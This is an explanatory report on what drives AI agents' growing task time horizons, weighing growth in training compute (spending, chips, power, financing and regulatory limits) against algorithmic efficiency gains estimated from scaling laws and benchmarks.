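# Compute scaling and algorithmic improvement as drivers of AI progress on long tasks

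## What do time horizon, compute and algorithmic progress mean?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, that it can use for many steps in a row without help. Since 2019, the length of the tasks that agents can finish has grown exponentially, from a couple of seconds of human work to many hours. Over the same period, developers used more compute (arithmetic done on computer chips) for each new generation of models, and researchers found training methods that get better results from the same compute. Chips, electricity and money are finite, so compute may not keep growing at its past pace. The effect of a slowdown on task length would depend on how much of the past growth in task length came from compute and how much from better methods.

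### How METR measures a time horizon

Time horizon is the usual measure of the length of tasks an AI agent can complete. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability, which is 50% unless another figure is given. Task length is the time a skilled human takes to complete the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a paper from the research non-profit METR, introduced the measure in March 2025.

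METR measures tasks by how long they take people, partly because an ordinary benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty. Models fail nearly all of it at first and pass nearly all of it a few years later, after which it is no longer useful for comparing them. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the METR researcher David Rein explained that the team wanted a single axis that could cover many years of progress. They also wanted to factor out expertise, because models could already answer science questions that few people can, yet struggled with errands. Rein's intuition, which he called hard to pin down, was that the time a suitably trained person needs is closer to the number of actions a task requires.

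To measure time horizon, METR times paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, as they attempt each task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, or uses an estimate where it has no usable human time. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to each agent's results. The curve gives the probability of success as a function of the logarithm of human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which that probability is 50%.

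A small example, with invented numbers, shows the steps. Four engineers attempt a task. One gives up, and the others finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes. The geometric mean is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, which is 60 minutes, so the task counts as one hour long. (The ordinary average would be 70 minutes, because the slowest person pulls it up.) An agent now attempts 20 tasks of 15 minutes, 20 of one hour and 20 of four hours, and completes 16, 10 and 4 of them. The logistic curve has the form

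p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t / h is 1 and p is one half. With h at 60 minutes and β at 1, the curve gives 80%, 50% and 20% for the three lengths, which matches the agent's results exactly. Its 50% horizon is therefore one hour and its 80% horizon 15 minutes. A later agent with the same β that completes half of the four-hour tasks has a horizon of four hours, two doublings on.

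Real data fit the curve less neatly. The best model at the time of the March 2025 release, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes. According to the critique *How to game the METR plot*, it completed about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long and none of those between two and four. Those failures on the longer tasks lowered the fitted curve and put the crossing point just under an hour.

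The 80% horizon addresses the objection that 50% success is a low bar. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, with nearly the same doubling time (204 days against 207). The similar doubling times are weaker evidence than they look, because both horizons come from the same curve, which has only two adjustable parameters. METR (2026) has pointed out that a model's 80% horizon can fall because the model got better at tasks it usually fails.

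A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are based on people new to the project, such as freelance contractors. When Kwa and colleagues tested a handful of issues from their own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

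Long horizons are harder to measure because the method needs many tasks of about that length, and evaluators have to pay people to do them. As of May 2026, METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

### The seven-month doubling

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, ranging from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. The team wrote the other 66, which are single steps of one to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files probably holds a password. It added these because the early models failed at nearly everything longer. People made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours.

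METR tested 12 leading models from 2019 to 2025 on these tasks. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, added in a revision of the paper after the model's release in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the horizon against release date gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. This exponential trend fitted the data far better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. In January 2026, METR recomputed the long-run trend with more tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and got a doubling time of 196 days.

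The growth rate of time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate. If the chosen tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, and the growth rate hardly changes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. One bias that could still distort the growth rate couldn't be tested with the available data. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are. The scale itself is also in doubt, because Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the step from 3 to 30 minutes much easier for AI than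 the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The argument over compute also starts with this paper, in an appendix. Kwa and colleagues noted that the compute used to train the most impressive language models had grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2. They thought it unclear whether the world had the capacity for many more such increases within five years. They expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", and more investment in algorithms to partly compensate. They did not quantify either effect, and left such modelling out of the paper's scope.

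### Three uses of compute

Compute is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a chip. Any compute figure needs to specify which compute it covers, because developers use compute in at least three ways.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It includes pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and all later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted towards the attempts that score well. Experiment compute is used to test ideas, for example by training small models or comparing two methods, and it includes failed runs that researchers learn from. None of it is used to train the released model, but without it researchers would have few ways to find out which methods work. Inference compute is what the finished model uses while working on a task.

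Inference compute also affects the time horizon, because a model allowed to think longer can sometimes complete more tasks. All the models for which Kwa and colleagues plotted costs did better with larger budgets, though most levelled off far below the maximum. More than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged, so there was room to spend more.

Algorithmic progress means improvement in methods or data that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. If a developer needs 3 × 10^24 FLOP to reach some level of performance, and 10^24 FLOP to reach it two years later, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Despite the name, algorithmic progress includes cleaner training text as well as better network design.

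Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If a reference model was trained with 10^24 FLOP, a successor trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and the same methods has three times the effective compute. So does a successor trained with 10^24 FLOP and methods three times as efficient. A successor with both changes has nine times the effective compute. The definition treats more compute and better methods as interchangeable, which is a simplification because some methods yield a larger gain in big training runs than in small ones.

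### Growth rates and doubling times

Comparing these quantities means converting between doubling times and yearly growth. The most convenient form is the logarithmic growth rate, which is the natural logarithm of 2 (0.69) divided by the doubling time in years. For a doubling time of seven months, or 0.583 years, the rate is 0.69 / 0.583 = 1.19. Raising e (about 2.718) to this power gives 3.3, so a horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year. The faster trend that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* has a doubling time of 3.6 months, which gives a logarithmic rate of 2.31 and growth of about tenfold a year.

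Logarithmic growth rates are useful because they add when the underlying quantities multiply. If compute and efficiency each triple every year, each grows at a rate of 1.10 (the natural log of 3), and effective compute, their product, grows at 2.20, or ninefold a year. Each can then be credited with half of the growth, a share that is unclear from the multiples alone.

Over several years, small changes in a growth rate matter far more than errors in the starting level. Kwa and colleagues illustrated this with o1, an OpenAI model with a time horizon of 39 minutes. Going from 39 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes eight doublings, or 4.8 years at the 218-day doubling time they used for this calculation. If o1's true horizon were only half as long, the month-long horizon would arrive 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years. A slowdown in compute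 growth would lengthen the doubling time.

### Why two steady trends cannot be separated

Kwa and colleagues cited an estimate that training compute doubled every 6 to 10 months. The time horizon's doubling time of seven months falls inside that range, but this does not show that doubling compute doubles the horizon.

The trends can't support that conclusion. Compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow at a steady rate, so each plots as a straight line against the date on a logarithmic scale. Any weighted sum of two straight lines is also a straight line, so if the horizon follows one too, infinitely many combinations of weights fit it equally well. METR's method doesn't help to choose among them, because it uses no information about how developers built the models. As Nguyen and Fithian observe, even the release dates are used only to chart the horizons, not to estimate them.

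Another invented case shows how much depends on the choice. Let compute grow fourfold a year (a rate of 1.39) while the horizon grows 3.3-fold (1.19). Call the percentage rise in time horizon for a 1% rise in effective compute the horizon elasticity. Then

1.19 = elasticity × (1.39 + growth rate of efficiency)

This equation has two unknowns, and each row of the table gives one solution. The last column shows how the time horizon would grow if compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year while efficiency kept improving at its previous rate.

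| Efficiency gain per year | Horizon elasticity | Compute's share of past growth | Yearly horizon growth after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 100% | 1.8-fold |
| 3-fold | 0.48 | 56% | 2.4-fold |
| 10-fold | 0.32 | 38% | 2.6-fold |

All three rows fit the past perfectly. After the slowdown, the doubling time rises from seven months to 14 in the first row and to just under nine in the last. The table also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that efficiency keeps improving at its old pace whatever happens to compute. Finding better methods takes experiments, which require compute. If halving compute's logarithmic growth rate also halved that of efficiency, every row would end at 1.8-fold growth a year, and the forecast would not depend on how much of the past progress came from each.

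Separating the effects of compute and better methods requires cases in which the two did not move together. These could be two models released in the same month with very different amounts of training compute, an old and a new method run with equal compute, or a period of years when compute growth changed but the pace of research did not. The first kind is the easiest to find but separates the two effects least well, because the developers with the most compute may also have the best unpublished methods.

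## How fast has compute grown, and what could slow it?

From 2010 to 2024, the training compute of leading AI models grew four- to fivefold a year. The research institute Epoch AI estimated this range in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024) by fitting trends to several groups of models. For all notable models, growth was 4.1-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, it was 5.3-fold over the whole period but only 4.2-fold after about 2018. Epoch tentatively suggests that growth slowed because early experiments were small relative to the chips available, so developers could scale up quickly until training runs passed about 10^22 FLOP and began to need large dedicated clusters.

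This slowdown came too early to help separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, because METR's time horizon estimates begin with GPT-2 in 2019.

Epoch AI's newest estimate is that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that little is known about closed models released since early 2025. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year used under 10^26 FLOP. The fivefold trend describes the largest runs, which don't necessarily produce the best models.

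### Spending, chip prices and longer runs

A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, using faster chips or running them for longer. Epoch AI estimated that, for the largest models since 2018, the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and the length of the training run 1.53-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, faster chips for 27% and longer runs for 33%.

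Growth in compute can also be divided into higher spending and cheaper computation. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. This is amortized cost, which counts only the part of the hardware's life that a run uses up. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these figures imply that compute grew 3.1-fold a year (2.4 × 1.3), less than the estimated 4.2-fold. The estimates cover different years and models, and developers also learned to keep their chips busier. Rising spending accounts for roughly 60% of the growth and cheaper computation for about 20%, with the rest unexplained.

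Part of the growth in training compute has come from longer runs. A run that lasts twice as long costs about twice as much, but it needs no extra chips, buildings or power lines. This source of growth is close to its end. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, runs have been lengthening about 1.4-fold a year, and runs much longer than a year are unlikely because their methods would be out of date by the time they finished. If OpenAI trained GPT-4 for about 100 days in 2022, as outsiders have speculated, that trend reaches a full year in 2026. Compute growth, which Epoch puts at 4.8-fold a year since 2020, would then drop to 3.4-fold unless developers added hardware faster than before.

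### OpenAI's total compute since 2018

No developer publishes its development compute (training and experiment compute combined). In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated it for OpenAI from 2018 to 2025. They took dollar figures from OpenAI's non-profit tax filings and Epoch's data, and excluded the cost of serving users, which they assumed was zero in 2018 and 2022. They converted dollars into FLOP by guessing which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them.

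A rough calculation shows how much those guesses affect the estimate. Suppose a company spends $1 billion renting H100s, the Nvidia chip the industry uses as a standard of comparison, at $2 an hour. That buys 500 million chip-hours. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP a second at 16-bit precision. If the company achieves 30% of that, it gets 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP. At $3 an hour and 20% utilization, it gets 2.4 × 10^26, less than half as much. Making the same percentage error every year wouldn't change the estimated growth rate, but misjudging when the company moved to better chips would.

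In estimates by Whitfill and colleagues, development compute grew roughly exponentially, at nearly the same rate as the time horizons of OpenAI's models. If those horizons doubled about every seven months, development compute grew a little over threefold a year.

Electrical capacity provides a separate check on compute growth. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures to the equivalent of about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100s, using the specifications of the chips OpenAI probably had. Computing power grew about fourfold a year, faster than electrical capacity, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Dividing OpenAI's reported $16 billion of cloud spending in 2025 by plausible hourly prices gives a similar result. These estimates include the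 chips that serve users, so they match the growth of development compute only if the share used for development stayed about the same. They exclude the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add 25%.

Estimates for other companies are less precise. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts Google DeepMind at 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and products such as advertising.

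Growth in the leading labs' compute spending showed no sign of slowing as of November 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that this spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Anthropic's rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Because chips are getting 30% more cost-effective a year, threefold growth in spending means about fourfold growth in compute.

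### Longer waits for bigger projects

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, 2025) argues that uncertain returns make investors more likely to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase in compute than for a thousandfold increase all at once. They can then see what the resulting models earn before deciding on the next increase. Each increase takes as long as the slowest thing that has to be built, and larger increases require things that take longer to build, so compute growth would slow.

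| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

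Edelman and Ho concluded that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. They estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute and was growing it 2.2-fold a year, which would produce a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With the longer waits, that date moves to around 2035. Reaching $1 trillion in ten years means the dollar value of the compute grows 1.5-fold a year on average. Because chips also improve, compute itself would grow about twofold a year, instead of nearly threefold at the old pace.

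On this argument, the slowdown starts immediately and gets worse with scale. Growth in the total stock of chips slows first. Edelman and Ho thought training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if labs diverted chips from other uses.

So far, spending has sped up, not slowed as the argument predicts. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 figure. Some waits for data centers have also shortened. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but by June 2026, Epoch AI's list of planned data centers gave January 2028 as the date it would reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents.

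According to the same list, the computing capacity of the largest single data center doubled every seven months from August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year, and reached about 760,000 H100 equivalents in May 2026. If Hyperion opens on time, growth will be slightly slower from May 2026 to the start of 2028, at 2.7-fold a year, but projects of this size often run late.

The constraint in the last row of the table is the hardest to get around. If OpenAI's spending kept tripling, it would pass $300 billion a year in 2028. Chip factories take four to five years to build, so construction would have to have started in 2023 or 2024 for them to be ready by then. Edelman and Ho's general argument has held up poorly in its first year, but I would not assume the same about chip factories, because no lab has yet needed them at this scale.

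### Power, chips, data and latency

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030. The last column below gives the steady yearly growth rate that would take the largest run from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025 to each limit in mid-2030.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP | Yearly growth allowed |
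|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus (1–5 GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 1.8- to 3.6-fold |
| Power across many sites (2–45 GW) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2.1- to 5.3-fold |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 2.9- to 6.3-fold |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 2.6- to 13-fold |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 5.7- to 11-fold |

Overall, Epoch judged that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible, with power the first constraint and chips the second. Starting from Grok 4, that allows training compute to grow 3.3-fold a year.

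The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s using 4 × 10^25 FLOP. At 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment, the chips needed 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's requirement, or roughly 6 GW. Epoch expected about 30 GW to be available for AI in the whole United States by 2030. If the best-supplied company had a third of this and gave 80% of its share to one run, it would have about 8 GW, slightly more than the run would need.

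Companies' plans have since outgrown that forecast. OpenAI alone now aims for 30 GW by 2030, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI To Scale-Up AI Compute Capacity To A Whopping 30GW By 2030*. It also announced that it had met its goal of 10 GW in the United States years before the 2029 deadline, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal years ahead*. Much of that capacity is under contract, though, including 3 GW signed in the previous 90 days. OpenAI also paused a British project because of energy costs and dropped a Norwegian one.

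Even if OpenAI meets its targets, its compute will grow more slowly after 2027. It forecast capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 GW, capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025 to 2027, then 1.4-fold a year to reach 30 GW at the end of 2030. With chips getting about 1.3 times as efficient each year, compute would grow a bit over threefold a year until 2027 and less than twofold a year after that.

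Chip production looks less restrictive than it did in 2024. Epoch's central estimate was 100 million H100 equivalents devoted to training. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million for all AI uses, and the world's stock had tripled in a year. At that pace, the total would reach 100 million in another year and a half. For now, supply is tight, and Epoch AI noted that the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% in 2026. High-bandwidth memory, one of the two bottlenecks in the 2024 study, has risen from 52% of AI chips' component costs in early 2024 to 63%, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

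The range for data is wide because nobody knows how useful images, video and AI-written text will be for training once developers run short of human-written text. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov argues that this decade's pretraining will use up the available human-written text. The shortage would mainly affect pretraining, since in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts.

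Latency is the most distant of the four constraints, since power or money would run out well before it mattered. Training proceeds in steps, and each step has to wait for the one before, which limits how much computation fits into a few months. Processing more text in each step helps only up to a point.

### The leading labs' share of the world's chips

OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the chip industry for a while by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI estimated that the two companies used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, a 20% share would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's stock.

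That supply is growing more slowly than before. Epoch AI found that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Hints of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant. Growth in the labs' computing power would therefore fall from fourfold a year to between 2.5- and threefold, probably around 2028 to 2030, and sooner if Google, Meta and xAI expand just as fast. To keep up fourfold growth after that, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch considers that feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

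### Can the money keep up?

Most of the money comes from five companies: Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. In January 2026, analysts expected the big cloud companies to spend about $485 billion on capital projects that year. By July, their forecast had risen to about $730 billion, according to Reuters figures cited by The Next Web (2026). Spending had been growing about 70% a year, which would put the 2025 total near $430 billion.

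The cash these companies generate has grown only 23% a year. In the second quarter of 2026, their combined capital spending rose above that cash, turning their free cash flow negative, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). The companies are still very profitable, but they now need outside money to keep building. FactSet (2026) describes them turning to debt, new shares and large leases. If capital spending and cash both kept growing at these rates, outside money would have to cover more than a quarter of capital spending by mid-2027 and nearly half by mid-2028.

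Lenders have so far been willing to finance the growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, which the company announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. About $35 billion of the debt pays for chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which helps make those chips, promised to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected portion. Epoch concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. The arrangement also weakens Edelman and Ho's case, since these investors didn't wait to see what the previous round of spending had earned. But the arrangement depends on guarantees from companies that profit from the boom, so a fall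 in demand would hurt both the borrower and the guarantor.

Without outside funding, capital spending could grow no faster than cash flow. If that growth were 23% a year and chips became 30% more cost-effective annually, the compute added each year would grow about 1.6-fold. Analysts already expect spending growth close to this rate. Murugaboopathy and Dogra, in *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure*, cite forecasts that annual capital spending will be $534 billion higher in 2027 than in 2025, when it was $430 billion. That implies growth of about 30% in 2027. However, analysts badly underestimated spending for 2026 and may be doing the same for 2027.

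How long lenders stay interested will depend on revenue. OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025, and its annualized revenue had passed $40 billion by August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that annualized revenue was about $50 billion by the end of November but had barely changed in two months.

OpenAI's spending plans have changed considerably. In 2025, CEO Sam Altman spoke of committing $1.4 trillion to 30 GW of capacity. Reuters' *OpenAI Plans $600 Billion Spend on Compute through 2030* (2026) reported a lower target in February, $600 billion through 2030, tied to a forecast of more than $280 billion in revenue that year. The company later raised its projection to about $750 billion, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's planned cloud spending hits $750 billion as computing efforts ramp up* (2026).

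The $750 billion implies slower growth in OpenAI's spending. If OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026 and a total of $750 billion from 2026 through 2030, its spending would grow about 1.6-fold a year, compared with threefold recently. Its compute would then grow about twofold a year, close to what OpenAI's power targets imply. Whitfill and colleagues used an older forecast of OpenAI's spending, from 2025, to estimate how much a slowdown would delay AI progress on longer tasks.

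### Votes, chip rules and deliberate limits

Local opposition could make the waits longer. On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted. Developers can look for sites elsewhere, so such votes are more likely to delay projects than to cap compute. There is no good estimate of the delay.

US export rules affect Chinese developers most. Since November 19, 2026, advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have required a US license, even outside China. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to these chips entirely.

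Governments could also slow development deliberately. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options, the first of which is a mandatory temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. It argues that the US government could impose this pause with almost no preparation. Unlike a shortage of power or chips, a legal limit could take effect at any time and hold growth to any rate the government chose, including zero.

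### Slower growth and lower levels

Most of these constraints would slow the growth of compute, but developers would still have more of it every year. Losing access to rented chips or obeying a strict cap would instead reduce the amount they have.

Suppose a developer's compute has been growing fourfold a year. If the developer loses 90% of its compute and then resumes fourfold growth, it regains its original level of compute after 1.7 years and stays 1.7 years behind its old path. If its growth slows to twofold a year instead, it is better off at first, but a tenfold increase now takes 3.3 years rather than 1.7, and a hundredfold increase takes 6.6 years rather than 3.3. The delay keeps growing for as long as the slower growth lasts.

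If spending on AI chips stayed flat, the world's stock of AI compute would keep growing, but more slowly. The stock tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the computing power in place at the end of that year was new. If companies had kept buying the same amount each year and retired nothing, the stock would have grown 1.7-fold in the next year and 1.4-fold in the year after. With chips improving by 30% a year, it would have grown 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold. A lab that rents its chips would fare worse, because it has to pay for all its compute again every year. On a flat budget, its compute would grow only as fast as rental prices fell, and they rose in 2026.

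## How fast have algorithms improved, and where did the gains come from?

Researchers can count compute in chips and dollars, but they have to infer algorithmic progress from results. They usually do this by estimating how much compute an older method would have needed to match a newer model.

That calculation requires a scaling law, a formula for how performance improves with compute when the method stays the same. For language models, the usual measure of performance is pretraining loss. It falls as compute grows, but never below a certain floor, because text is partly unpredictable. The gap between the loss and the floor shrinks by roughly the same percentage with each tenfold increase in compute.

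Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 2022 method reaches a gap of 0.80 with 10^22 FLOP, and that every tenfold increase in compute shrinks the gap by 20%. The same method would reach 0.64 with 10^23 FLOP. In 2024, a new method reaches 0.64 with 10^22 FLOP. The old method would have needed ten times as much compute, so algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

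The result depends heavily on the slope of the old method's curve. If a tenfold increase in compute shrank the gap by only 10%, the old method would need about 130 times as much compute to shrink it from 0.80 to 0.64. Estimated progress would then be more than elevenfold a year, even though the two models and their losses are the same.

Researchers can estimate the slope from published models or by training their own. Some published models are very large, but they differ from each other in many ways at once. Researchers who train their own models can avoid that problem, but those outside the leading labs can rarely afford to do so at a large scale.

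### A halving every eight months up to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023. About 231 had a known size, date and amount of training data, along with a score on one of three standard collections of text. The researchers began with an existing scaling law:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

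Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), D is the amount of training text, E is the floor, and A, B, α and β are constants. To account for algorithmic progress, N becomes N × e^(pt) and D becomes D × e^(qt), where t is the number of years since a reference date. The formula therefore treats a newer model as if it had more parameters and training text than it really has. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so better algorithms multiply effective compute by e^(p + q) each year.

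The team compared about 90 versions of this formula by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). This means efficiency rose 2.7-fold a year (range: 1.8 to 6.3).

One estimate of the total gain from algorithmic improvement between 2014 and 2023 is about 22,000-fold. No comparison in the underlying data shows a gain that large, because early researchers never trained their models with enough compute for such a comparison.

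Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. The team also divided up the improvement in performance itself using Shapley values, which average how much each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be added. Compute accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5% to 40%. The share due to algorithms fell over time. It was about 41% between a typical model from 2012 and one from 2016, but 7% between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3.

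Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that the formula treats all developers as having equally good algorithms in any given year. Some developers have better methods than others, and know this when they choose how much compute and data to use. A developer with excellent methods may not need the most data to release the best model. If that is common, the models with the most data tend to come from developers with weaker methods, and extra data looks less useful than it is. The fitted curve is then too flat, which makes the estimate of algorithmic progress too high, as in the invented example.

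Ho and colleagues may have overstated the rate of algorithmic progress. Their fit put the exponent β, which measures how much extra data helps, at about 0.04, while controlled experiments put it at about 0.37. Taken at face value, this difference means they overstated the logarithmic rate of progress ninefold, and the true gain was only about 1.1-fold a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the studies differ in other ways too. The fit could instead understate progress if the developers with the best methods also have the most data.

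### Sixfold a year on benchmarks

Pretraining loss does not reflect changes developers make to a model after pretraining. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) instead measured progress by combining 1,324 benchmark scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale. Their method, which also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. METR uses a similar curve based on task length.

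The team then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation had four models of different sizes built with the same recipe, so the differences within a generation should come from compute alone. The average slope was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain in efficiency is e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about sixfold.

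The slope again matters a great deal:

| Models used to estimate the slope | k | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 6-fold |
| All models with known training compute | 0.22 | 2.7-fold |

The estimate in the last row is probably too low. Newer models tend to have more compute and better methods, so fitting one line through all of them attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. The uncertainty range across the three Llama generations is from no progress to 50-fold a year. The team was suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

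A sixfold yearly gain implies that algorithms matter more than the 2024 study estimated. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year. With training compute held fixed, better algorithms and data would have raised it by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the total, though the uncertainty in that estimate allows a share anywhere from a fifth to nine-tenths.

The 2025 estimate is higher than the 2024 one for several reasons. Benchmark scores reflect gains from training after pretraining, which the earlier study deliberately excluded. Scores also rise when the training data resembles the test questions. The newer data include the first reasoning models (trained to work through a problem before answering), whereas the older data end in 2023.

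Uncounted compute may also explain some of the extra gain. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and estimates of the small model's training compute usually leave out the compute used by the larger one. The team excluded models known to be distilled, but developers often don't disclose distillation. The two estimates don't clearly conflict, though, because the top of the 2024 range is 6.3-fold a year.

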